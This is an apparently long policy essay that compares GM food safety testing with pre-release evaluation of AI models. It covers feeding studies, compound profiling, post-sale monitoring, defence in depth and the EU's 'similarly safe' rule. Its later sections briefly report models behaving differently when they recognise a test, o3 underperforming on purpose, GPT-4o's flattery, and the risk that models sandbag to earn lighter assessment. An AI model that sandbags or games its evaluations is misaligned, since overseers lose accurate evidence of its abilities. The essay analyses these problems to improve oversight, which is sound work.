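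The committee also found that in many studies, researchers reported statistically significant differences, often of 10% to 30%, and dismissed them as biologically irrelevant without giving a normal range. In one study, rats ate insect-resistant maize for three generations, and their livers and kidneys differed in weight from those of the control rats. The researchers thought this did not matter, and they may have been right, since some such differences arise by chance. Many studies also used GM and ordinary crops from different places, so the soil or weather could have caused the differences. The committee wanted researchers to decide before a study how large a difference would matter, and to use enough animals to detect it.

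One experiment came close to testing whether a feeding study can detect a toxin. Researchers gave rice a gene for a kidney-bean lectin known to be toxic, then fed rats a diet of 60% GM rice for 90 days. They found no meaningful difference from rats fed ordinary rice. When they added purified lectin to the diet, at 0.1%, the rats' intestines, stomachs and pancreases changed in weight. So the toxin could affect rats, but the standard comparison had not detected it in the rice. The rice may have contained too little lectin to do harm, the lectin may be harmless when enclosed in the grain, or the study may have failed to detect harm that did occur.

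The European Union later paid for larger and more careful trials. Researchers in the GRACE project fed rats an insect-resistant maize called MON810 for 90 days, and for a year in one study. They found no harm, and concluded that such studies add little unless earlier tests give a reason to do them. Testbiotech complained that the researchers had explained away some significant differences. In the G-TwYST project, researchers tested NK603, the maize from Séralini's study, for two years. Their cancer study had 50 rats of each sex per group and diets containing up to 33% GM maize, and they found no harmful effect.

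G-TwYST is good evidence that Séralini's alarming results were not due to the maize. It could still have missed a small increase in cancer, because researchers could not tell one extra case among 100 rats from the tumours that old rats get anyway.

### Measuring thousands of compounds at once

Untargeted profiling comes close to measuring everything, rather than only the items on a battery's list. Transcriptomics measures the RNA messages that a plant's genes produce, proteomics measures its proteins, and metabolomics measures small molecules such as sugars, vitamins and toxins. One analysis can cover thousands of substances without anyone choosing them beforehand.

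One review covered 44 studies that profiled GM plants, and a later update brought the total to 60. Most of the studies found that a GM plant differed less from its parent than conventional varieties differed from each other. Weather and the age of the seed or fruit also affected the results.

Profiling has found things that nobody predicted. In one comparison, a glyphosate-tolerant soybean had more of three amino acids and several flavonoids than ordinary soybean, and lacked one compound. The researchers suggested that the enzyme added to protect the soybean from glyphosate might work slightly differently from the plant's own. The National Academies had not heard this suggestion before.

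In *Unintended changes in protein expression revealed by proteomic analysis of seeds*, Chen, Bodulovic and colleagues profiled the proteins in CSIRO's GM peas and found changes to proteins other than the intended one. CSIRO had measured the peas' composition in the ordinary way and reported no significant differences, although Valenta and Spök thought published data suggested otherwise.

Regulators have not made profiling a standard requirement, mainly because they would not know what to do with the results. Among 5,000 compounds, chance alone would produce about 250 significant differences at the 5% level, and even a real difference is hard to interpret. Scientists have never tested most plant compounds for toxicity, so an assessor who learns that a GM potato contains 40% more of an obscure one has nothing to compare the figure with. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council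 warned in 2004 that chemists had become better at detecting changes in food than at saying what those changes meant for health.

Some scientists have suggested using profiles as a first screen. A laboratory would profile many varieties that people already eat safely and check whether the new plant fell within their range. Only a plant outside that range would need further study. Scientists would not have to interpret every compound, but they would need large shared databases and agreed methods. The approach also rests on the same assumption as substantial equivalence, that a food is safe if it is not unusual.

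The National Academies thought profiling was more likely than current methods to find a change outside the normal range. That makes it useful for choosing what to test next, but it cannot replace the tests, because someone still has to find out what an unusual compound does.

### Could anyone have detected harm after sale?

Americans have eaten GM soybean and maize since 1996, while people in Britain have eaten very little of either. The National Academies used this as a rough natural experiment, comparing disease rates before and after 1996 and, where possible, between the two countries.

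| Condition | United States | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Some types rose and others fell, with no obvious change after 1996 | Similar patterns in Britain |
| Food allergy | Rising | Hospital admissions rose at about the same rate in Britain |
| Coeliac disease | Rising since before 1996 | A similar rise in Britain |
| Autism | A steep rise from the early 1990s | A similar rise in Britain |
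| Obesity | Rose until about 2009, and no faster after 1996 | None |
| Chronic kidney disease | Rose from 12% to 14% of adults by 1999–2004, then levelled off | None, but the population was ageing and had more diabetes |

These comparisons are good evidence that GM foods did not cause a large part of the rise in any of these conditions, but they are much less informative about small effects. Recorded coeliac disease among American military personnel rose fivefold between 1999 and 2008, from 1.3 to 6.5 per 100,000, and researchers still could not say how much of this came from better diagnosis. Researchers who cannot fully explain a fivefold rise would not be able to detect a 2% rise caused by one ingredient. Some cancers also take decades to develop, and the committee's figures ended in 2011.

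A new allergy would be especially easy to miss. Suppose a GM protein caused reactions in one American in 10,000, or about 33,000 people. Between 1% and 6% of people say they have reacted at some time to each of the most common food allergens, such as milk or peanuts. Even at 1%, that is more than three million Americans for each allergen, about a hundred times as many as would react to the new protein. A doctor who saw one of the 33,000 would probably suspect one of the common allergens. Until 2022 the United States did not require labels on GM foods, so the patient could not easily tell whether they had eaten any.

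The 2004 committee recommended more tracking after sale in some cases, such as when a new food had unusual levels of some compound or doctors saw an unexplained cluster of illness. It did not think every GM food needed this. A soybean with nearly the same composition as its parent, for example, would expose people to very little that was new.

For allergies in particular, the committee wanted testing both before and after sale. Twelve years later, the National Academies found that nobody had taken steps towards testing after sale, and acknowledged that it would be difficult. Drug companies can follow patients who know what they took and when, but people eat many foods at each meal. The committee suggested comparing allergy rates for a specific GM food between regions where people had eaten it for years and regions where they had not.

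Farm animals should be easier to monitor than people, because they eat more GM food and farmers control their diet. Between 1983 and 2011, American livestock went from eating no GM feed to eating mostly GM feed, and their health and growth kept improving at a steady rate. This is strong evidence against a large effect on young animals. But farmers slaughter most livestock young, so the records contain little data on older animals, and better farming could have hidden a small harm.

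The EU-funded MARLON project, which ran from 2012 to 2015, examined whether researchers could use livestock to monitor the effects of GM feed more systematically. Farm and veterinary records seldom showed how much GM feed a particular animal had eaten, a problem that better records could solve. But without a suspected illness, nobody knew which health measure to watch, and the same problem limits the tests before sale.

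### No harm found, or harm excluded?

"No evidence of harm" can mean that a careful search found nothing, that a search was too weak to find much, or that nobody searched. GM foods provide examples of all three.

Scientists have searched well enough to exclude some harms. If GM maize or soybean commonly made people ill within days, doctors would have noticed, and a large effect on growth would have been obvious in livestock. Researchers have also looked in the milk of cows and goats for the inserted genes and proteins of insect-resistant crops and found none. The National Academies concluded that gene transfer from GM crops to people posed no substantial risk. They based this on direct searches and on the many unlikely steps such a transfer would need.

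The search has been weaker for moderate changes in organs and blood, since most feeding studies could have missed a change of 10% or 20%. It has been weaker still for slow effects on people. The committee said that researchers can say fairly definitely whether a food will make someone sick tomorrow, but much less definitely whether eating it for many years will shorten their life by a year. The same is true of most ordinary foods.

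Researchers have done very little work on some possible effects. Studies found small changes in the gut bacteria of pigs that ate insect-resistant maize. The committee did not expect these changes to cause health problems, but it thought researchers had not adequately explored the subject. It could not point to any organised search for new allergies in people who already eat GM foods.

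## Does the critics' argument carry over from foods to AI models?

Critics of GM foods and critics of AI tests reason in much the same way:

1. A battery reveals only the effects that its tests can detect.
2. A new product may have other harmful effects.
3. So a pass does not show that the product is safe.
4. So nobody should release a product on the strength of a pass.

The third step follows from the first two. If one new potato is harmless and another contains a toxin that no test in the battery would detect, both pass, so someone who knows only that a potato has passed can't tell which of the two it is. This reasoning works just as well for two AI models.

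The critics' argument applies to every other product too. A conventionally bred potato may have effects that nobody has listed, and so may the older model that people will keep using if a developer holds back a new one. If the mere possibility of an unlisted effect were enough to block a release, nobody could release anything. To reach the fourth step, critics need the further premise that unlisted effects are likely and serious enough to outweigh the product's benefits.

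Suppose the battery has dealt with the listed harms. Let q be the chance that the product also has a serious unlisted effect, H the harm that effect would do, and B the benefit of releasing the product. On average, release is worthwhile if

B > q × H

In an example with invented figures, B is 20 and H is 1,000. If q is 1%, the expected hidden harm is 10 and the developer should release the product. If q is 5%, the expected harm is 50 and the developer should not. The product passes the same battery in both cases, so neither the pass nor the possibility of a hidden effect is enough to decide whether to release it.

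A pass gives some information about q, because hidden faults often occur with visible ones. A plant whose chemistry has changed may also grow oddly, and a model with emergent misalignment gives bad answers on many subjects. Suppose one new product in ten has a serious unlisted effect, and half of those fail a listed test, compared with a tenth of the others. Then about 6% of the products that pass (0.05/0.86) have an unlisted effect, compared with 10% of all new products. The actual reduction depends on how strongly listed and unlisted faults are correlated, which nobody seems to have measured for foods or models.

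### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The calculation assumes that someone can estimate q and H. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, has long argued that regulators often can't. He separates three situations that people tend to lump together as "risk". Under risk in his strict sense, regulators know the possible outcomes and can give each a credible probability. Under uncertainty, they can list the outcomes but have no sound basis for the probabilities. Under ignorance, they can't complete the list. (Stirling also uses the term "ambiguity" for disagreement about which outcomes matter or how to describe them, such as whether a model that reports its employer has behaved well.)

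Risk, uncertainty and ignorance all occur in AI testing. How often a model gives harmful advice is a matter of risk, because a developer can put an upper bound on the rate by sampling real conversations. Whether a model would enable an amateur to make a biological weapon is a matter of uncertainty, because people can name the outcome but the tests don't establish its probability. Calculator hacking was a matter of ignorance until somebody noticed it. In food safety, StarLink maize was a case of uncertainty, since nobody could settle whether it would cause allergies. The illness that followed the contaminated L-tryptophan was a case of ignorance, because it could not have been listed beforehand as a possible outcome.

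Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the same idea of uncertainty, from the economist Frank Knight, and say nobody knows whether regulators can put useful probabilities on the harms of AI. They also warn against assuming that the worst harm on record is the worst possible. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. House prices had fallen before, but the testers did not imagine how far they could fall.

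Testers can partly reduce their ignorance. The Good-Turing method, for example, estimates how often new kinds of failure will turn up. This helps testers estimate q, at least for failures common enough to leave traces in a sample. It doesn't help them estimate H, because the number of new kinds of failure doesn't indicate how bad the next one will be. Much of the disagreement about AI is therefore about H, and more testing of the usual sort won't resolve it.

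### What the AI critics add

Barnett and Thiergart offer reasons to think that unlisted dangers are especially likely in AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. In their paper on the limits of evaluations, they suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that people miss. People's list of threats would then leave out some that the model could find. They add that a system able to learn new skills on its own would have no fixed set of abilities to test.

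Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and outside experts to review the justifications. For high-risk systems, they want development to stop unless the assumptions very probably hold. One assumption is that the evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can currently justify that assumption for a model that acts on its own, so their rule, applied strictly today, would probably stop work on the most capable models. Only a very high estimate of the likely harm could justify stopping that work, and gaps in the tests are not a basis for such an estimate.

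In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer address the missing premise directly. They wrote the paper for a MIRI series, but the views are their own. They reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, which requires avoiding the mines you can detect, getting better at detecting them, and allowing for the ones you still can't detect. The frameworks did best at the first and hardly attempted the last.

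Collman and his co-authors want each company to estimate the chance that it has failed to anticipate a dangerous capability, and the total risk left after all its precautions. In the terms used above, they are asking for a value for q × H. They give a good example of what happens without one. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations posed a substantial risk, but it left out highly persuasive models because it did not yet understand them well enough. That is not a reason to think the risk from such models is small. Anthropic's 2026 *Risk Report* does make a separate argument about unknown misalignment, so some of this criticism is out of date.

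Collman and colleagues say that companies should give a number even if it is a guess, and point to NASA, which often publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure. Stirling's work suggests, however, that a number given in ignorance will look more reliable than it is. A guess would make a poor pass mark, but it would show where people disagree. If one company put the risk at 0.01% and another at 10%, nobody would expect another benchmark to settle the disagreement. Collman and colleagues believe that creating artificial superintelligence would most likely lead to disaster. A reader who rejects that belief can still accept their criticism of the frameworks, but has much less reason to agree that development should stop.

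The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the most widely supported version of the argument, and also the most cautious. More than 100 experts guided the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes an "evaluation gap" between what tests show before release and what a model does in use. Tests miss risks that arise when people use a model in new fields or for new tasks, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Red teams with little time or access also tend to miss faults, so a team that finds no risk has not shown that the risk is low. The report takes the third step of the argument but not the fourth, because it makes no specific policy recommendations.

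### Tests as one layer of several

Developers can reply that they never rely on a passed test alone. They also filter requests, monitor use, restrict access and respond to incidents. Bengio and colleagues call this defence in depth and compare it to fighting infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each sometimes fail but work far better together.

This is a strong reply when the layers fail independently. If there are three layers and each misses one harm in ten, only one harm in 1,000 gets past all of them. But if a developer writes its tests, filters and monitoring instructions from one hazard list, a harm missing from that list may get past all three. Suppose that 5% of harms are missing from the list and all three layers miss them. About 5.1% of harms will then get through, roughly 50 times the one in 1,000 expected if the layers failed independently.

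Some layers depend less on the list. A sandbox with no internet connection limits what an agent can do to outsiders, whatever its reason for trying. A small first release limits how many people a fault can reach. Bengio and his co-authors also mention controls on the materials needed for a biological attack, which would work even if nobody had noticed that a model could help with one. They expect layered defences to do less about broad effects on society, where there is often no single act to block.

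Layers also have to exist in practice. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in the United States in 2008, which found that five years later the drug companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up research. Those companies face an experienced regulator that can take products off the market, whereas AI developers mostly make such promises to themselves. A developer that justifies releasing a model early by promising to monitor it later should therefore show that the monitoring is already running.

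### The cost of waiting

The other main reply concerns B, the benefit of release. People already use AI in medicine, research and education, and they lose something when a better model arrives late. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* reports that strict testing before release gives strong assurance in fields such as aviation and nuclear energy, but takes a lot of resources and adapts slowly. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

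Carpenter and Ezell add that an imagined catastrophe should not by itself decide the matter, because someone can always think of a story in which a product ends the world. Regulators who responded to every such story with the strictest possible rule would be ignoring both the disaster's probability and what people would do to prevent it. But Carpenter and Ezell also accept that some harms could be very hard to recover from, which limits how far society can safely rely on trial and error.

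Suppose, as before, that the benefit is 20 a year and the expected hidden harm is 10. A three-month delay gives up 5 in benefit, so it is worthwhile only if it cuts the harm by more than half. Whether it does depends on how the developer uses the time. Running the same battery again would reduce the harm very little, but giving the model to a varied group of users and watching for surprises might reduce it considerably.

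It also matters who weighs the benefits against the harms. The developer collects much of the benefit, while an unexpected harm may fall on people who never used the product. A company can estimate honestly and still give too little weight to harms it won't bear. This is a reason to have someone else review the decision, in the food industry as much as in AI.

### Who has compared AI with other products?

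Very few people seem to have compared AI tests with the battery used on GM foods. Writers looking for comparisons have mostly turned to drugs, medical devices and the regulation of gene technology in general.

Microsoft has run the largest exercise comparing AI with other fields. In December 2024 it began gathering outside experts, who wrote case studies on civil aviation, cybersecurity, bank stress tests, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. Microsoft concludes that no analogy fits AI perfectly, but finds genome editing and nanoscience useful because their risks, like AI's, vary widely with the application. Testers in those two fields struggle to set a general threshold and find it easier once they know the intended product.

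In the podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* (Sullivan, Charo and Kluttz), Alta Charo, a professor of law and bioethics who co-wrote the genome-editing study, describes how American regulators separate the familiar from the new. She explains that a bioengineered food that is basically the same as existing foods can go on sale with notice but without prior approval, while a truly novel one has to go through a long process. Daniel Kluttz, who oversees sensitive uses of AI at Microsoft, describes a similar habit in his own team, which may worry less about a proposed use if it is "a new spin on an old thing".

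That is the idea behind substantial equivalence, although neither of them discusses the field trials, protein studies or feeding studies used to assess it. The idea also leaves open who decides what is familiar. In their case study for Microsoft, Charo and Andy Greenfield recall that some people saw editing crops as a continuation of ancient breeding, while others saw it as a break. People could argue in the same way about whether a new model is a better version of the last one or a new kind of product.

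Charo also distinguishes a hazard, which is something that can go wrong, from a risk, which is a hazard combined with its probability of doing harm. An unlisted effect is only a hazard until someone has some idea how likely it is to hurt anyone, so her distinction shows the same gap between the third and fourth steps. She thinks the answer depends on the application, and sums up the American approach as regulating the things that use genome editing rather than genome editing itself.

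Kluttz favors this approach for AI, though he grants that the match isn't exact. It suits a hospital's diagnostic tool, which has a definite job that testers can examine, but it suits a general model less well. GPT-4o's flattery was a fault in the model itself, and it affected people who wanted business advice as well as people who wanted comfort. A reviewer looking at one application at a time might have treated the flattery as a series of small local problems.

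Carpenter and Ezell ask whether drug approval could be a model for regulating AI. A drug company must run trials, and the regulator can refuse to let it sell the drug. They think this works because the product is an identifiable molecule, the regulator can see that the trials are taking place, and doctors know most of the things that can go wrong. Liver damage, for example, is well researched and has established measurements. The most capable AI models meet these conditions much less well. Fine-tuning a model or putting it in a new scaffold may change its risks, and there are no well-established indicators of catastrophic harm.

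Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI. The American drug law of 1906 let the government remove products from the market but did not require approval of new drugs before sale. Congress added that requirement only in the 1930s, as testing methods improved and crises forced it to act. A 2023 report by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was more enthusiastic about approval. Carpenter and Ezell count it among the proposals for licensing AI on the model of the US Food and Drug Administration. Both teams were writing about the agency's compulsory approval of drugs and medical devices, not its voluntary consultations on GM foods.

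In *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, Yusoff compares the EU's AI Act with Australia's Gene Technology Act, focusing on health care. The Australian law forbids all work with genetically modified organisms unless it falls into a permitted category, and it applies from the laboratory onwards. Under the AI Act, most duties begin when a company wants to put a finished system on the market, and the company does much of the assessment itself. Yusoff prefers the Australian approach because an AI system's risks can change as it passes from one company to another. Even a seemingly harmless note-taking tool for doctors can influence treatment if it puts invented details into a patient's record.

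The Australian regulator does not weigh economic benefits when it analyses risks. This makes its judgement of safety clearer, but anyone answering the argument about delay has to count benefits somewhere. Yusoff's article compares laws rather than test batteries, and it says little about whether particular tests find unexpected effects.

In *Governance of Engineered Crop Plants*, a set of slides on whether engineered crops hold lessons for engineered animals, the entomologist Fred Gould says that regulators used to judge a plant's potential risk by the process that made it, and that scientists can now measure the product directly. Chemists can list thousands of compounds in a potato, even if they can't say what all of them do. But nobody can yet produce anything like a full list of a trained model's tendencies, so AI regulators have a better reason than food regulators to pay attention to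 how developers make the product.

### Foods and models, point by point

None of these writers makes the rest of the comparison, which is inferred here from each product's record. A GM maize differs from ordinary maize by a few genes, and people have eaten maize for thousands of years. A new AI model can be compared only with earlier models, and people may have used the last one for three months. At 100 million conversations a day, that is nine billion conversations, enough to reveal common or dramatic faults but not what years of use do to people. The earlier models also have known faults, so showing that a new model closely resembles them does not show that it is safe.

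Foods are also more stable than AI models. The maize that farmers plant has the same inserted gene as the maize in the field trials, but an AI company can change a model's instructions overnight, as xAI did with Grok. The EU's AI Act includes a rule meant to address such changes in "high-risk" systems, such as some medical tools. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a "substantial modification" legally makes a system a new one, which the provider must then have assessed again. The paper traces the idea to rules on machinery.

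Providers need not repeat the assessment for every change. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats learning from users after release as a possible modification, but not behaviour that the provider anticipated in the first assessment. Nobody can tell when a change is substantial unless someone has defined which parts of an agent may change while it runs. One advantage of frequent updates is that a developer can correct a model within days, while a plant breeder may need years to produce a new variety.

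An AI model that recognises a test may change its behaviour in response, so a battery can miss even the effects it is designed to test. Maize can't recognise a field trial. It may grow differently in a drought or under heavier spraying, but testers can add those conditions. The first step of the critics' argument is therefore stronger for AI models than for foods. However, the direction of the error is less certain than critics sometimes imply, since OpenAI's models respected warnings less often in a test than in real work.

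Foods and AI models differ even more in their range of uses. People eat maize, feed it to animals or process it, and assessors can estimate how much anyone will consume. People ask a general AI model for almost anything, and their requests change as they learn what it can do. A hidden fault in a food harms people by accident, so a fault that affects one eater in a million remains rare. But some people search for ways to make a model cause harm, and once they find a hidden weakness they can use it again and again. Collman and colleagues make this point about cybersecurity, where a defender who covers 99% of the possible routes of attack may still lose nearly every time.

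A toxic food mainly hurts those who eat it, but an attacker could also use a model to hurt people who have never used it, for example by getting its help to release a virus. H could therefore be much higher for the most capable models than for a GM soybean. Past cases also give more reason to worry about q for AI models. In about thirty years of GM food sales, no one has confirmed that a GM food on the market harmed people's health, while AI developers have reported several harmful effects that their tests missed in less than two years. Most of those AI cases were far from catastrophic, so they are good evidence that unlisted or untested effects are common but weak evidence about the chance of a disaster.

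Harm after release is easier to trace for AI models than for GM foods. Few people know which GM foods they have eaten, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can usually record which version answered which user and what it said. OpenAI and Anthropic found many of their 2026 incidents by reviewing such records. But the records don't cover what happens after a conversation ends, and the developer has none when other people run a model on their own machines.

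The same difference determines whether anyone can recall a faulty product. StarLink corn had already reached taco shells by the time campaigners found it, and nobody could recall the shells people had eaten. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o in about a day. But if a developer has published a model's weights, or someone has stolen them, copies may stay in use indefinitely. Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug can sit on a shelf without much danger, whereas a thief could run a model that its developer had decided never to release.

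These points only partly favour the critics. When a hosted model's faults are modest, quick correction and good records make it more reasonable to release first and keep watching than it would be for a food. They don't help much with a model that could contribute to an irreversible disaster, and that is the case where the critics' further premise is most plausible.

### The EU's nearest counterpart to substantial equivalence

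The EU's Code of Practice gives developers lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already had a full assessment. Broadly, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question, or know of any change in its design, abilities or safeguards that would increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from trivial differences. If these conditions hold, the developer does not need independent outside evaluators for that harm.

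This method resembles substantial equivalence in food assessment and has the same practical merit. Developers release models every few weeks and outside evaluators are scarce, so it makes sense for the evaluators to concentrate on models that are new in some important way.

But people trust the reference model mainly because of its results on an earlier battery, whereas they trust the potato because people have eaten it for centuries. If the earlier battery missed an effect, the new model may share it, and comparing the two models would then show no difference. The conditions also cover only what the developer can foresee or already knows, so an unlisted effect would not count against the new model. The third step of the critics' argument therefore applies as fully to this comparison as to the original tests.

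A laboratory can trust a lower toxin reading from a potato, but a lower score on a test of dangerous skills may mean either that a model is less capable or that it underperformed on purpose, as o3 sometimes did. Under a rule that rewards lower scores, a model could get a lighter assessment by deliberately underperforming.

Small differences can also build up if developers compare each model only with the one before it. A quick benchmark could easily miss a 3% increase in risk, but after ten such increases, a model would be about a third riskier than the one that had the full assessment (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). Developers can avoid this by comparing every release with the fully assessed model and giving a new model the full assessment once the gap becomes noticeable.
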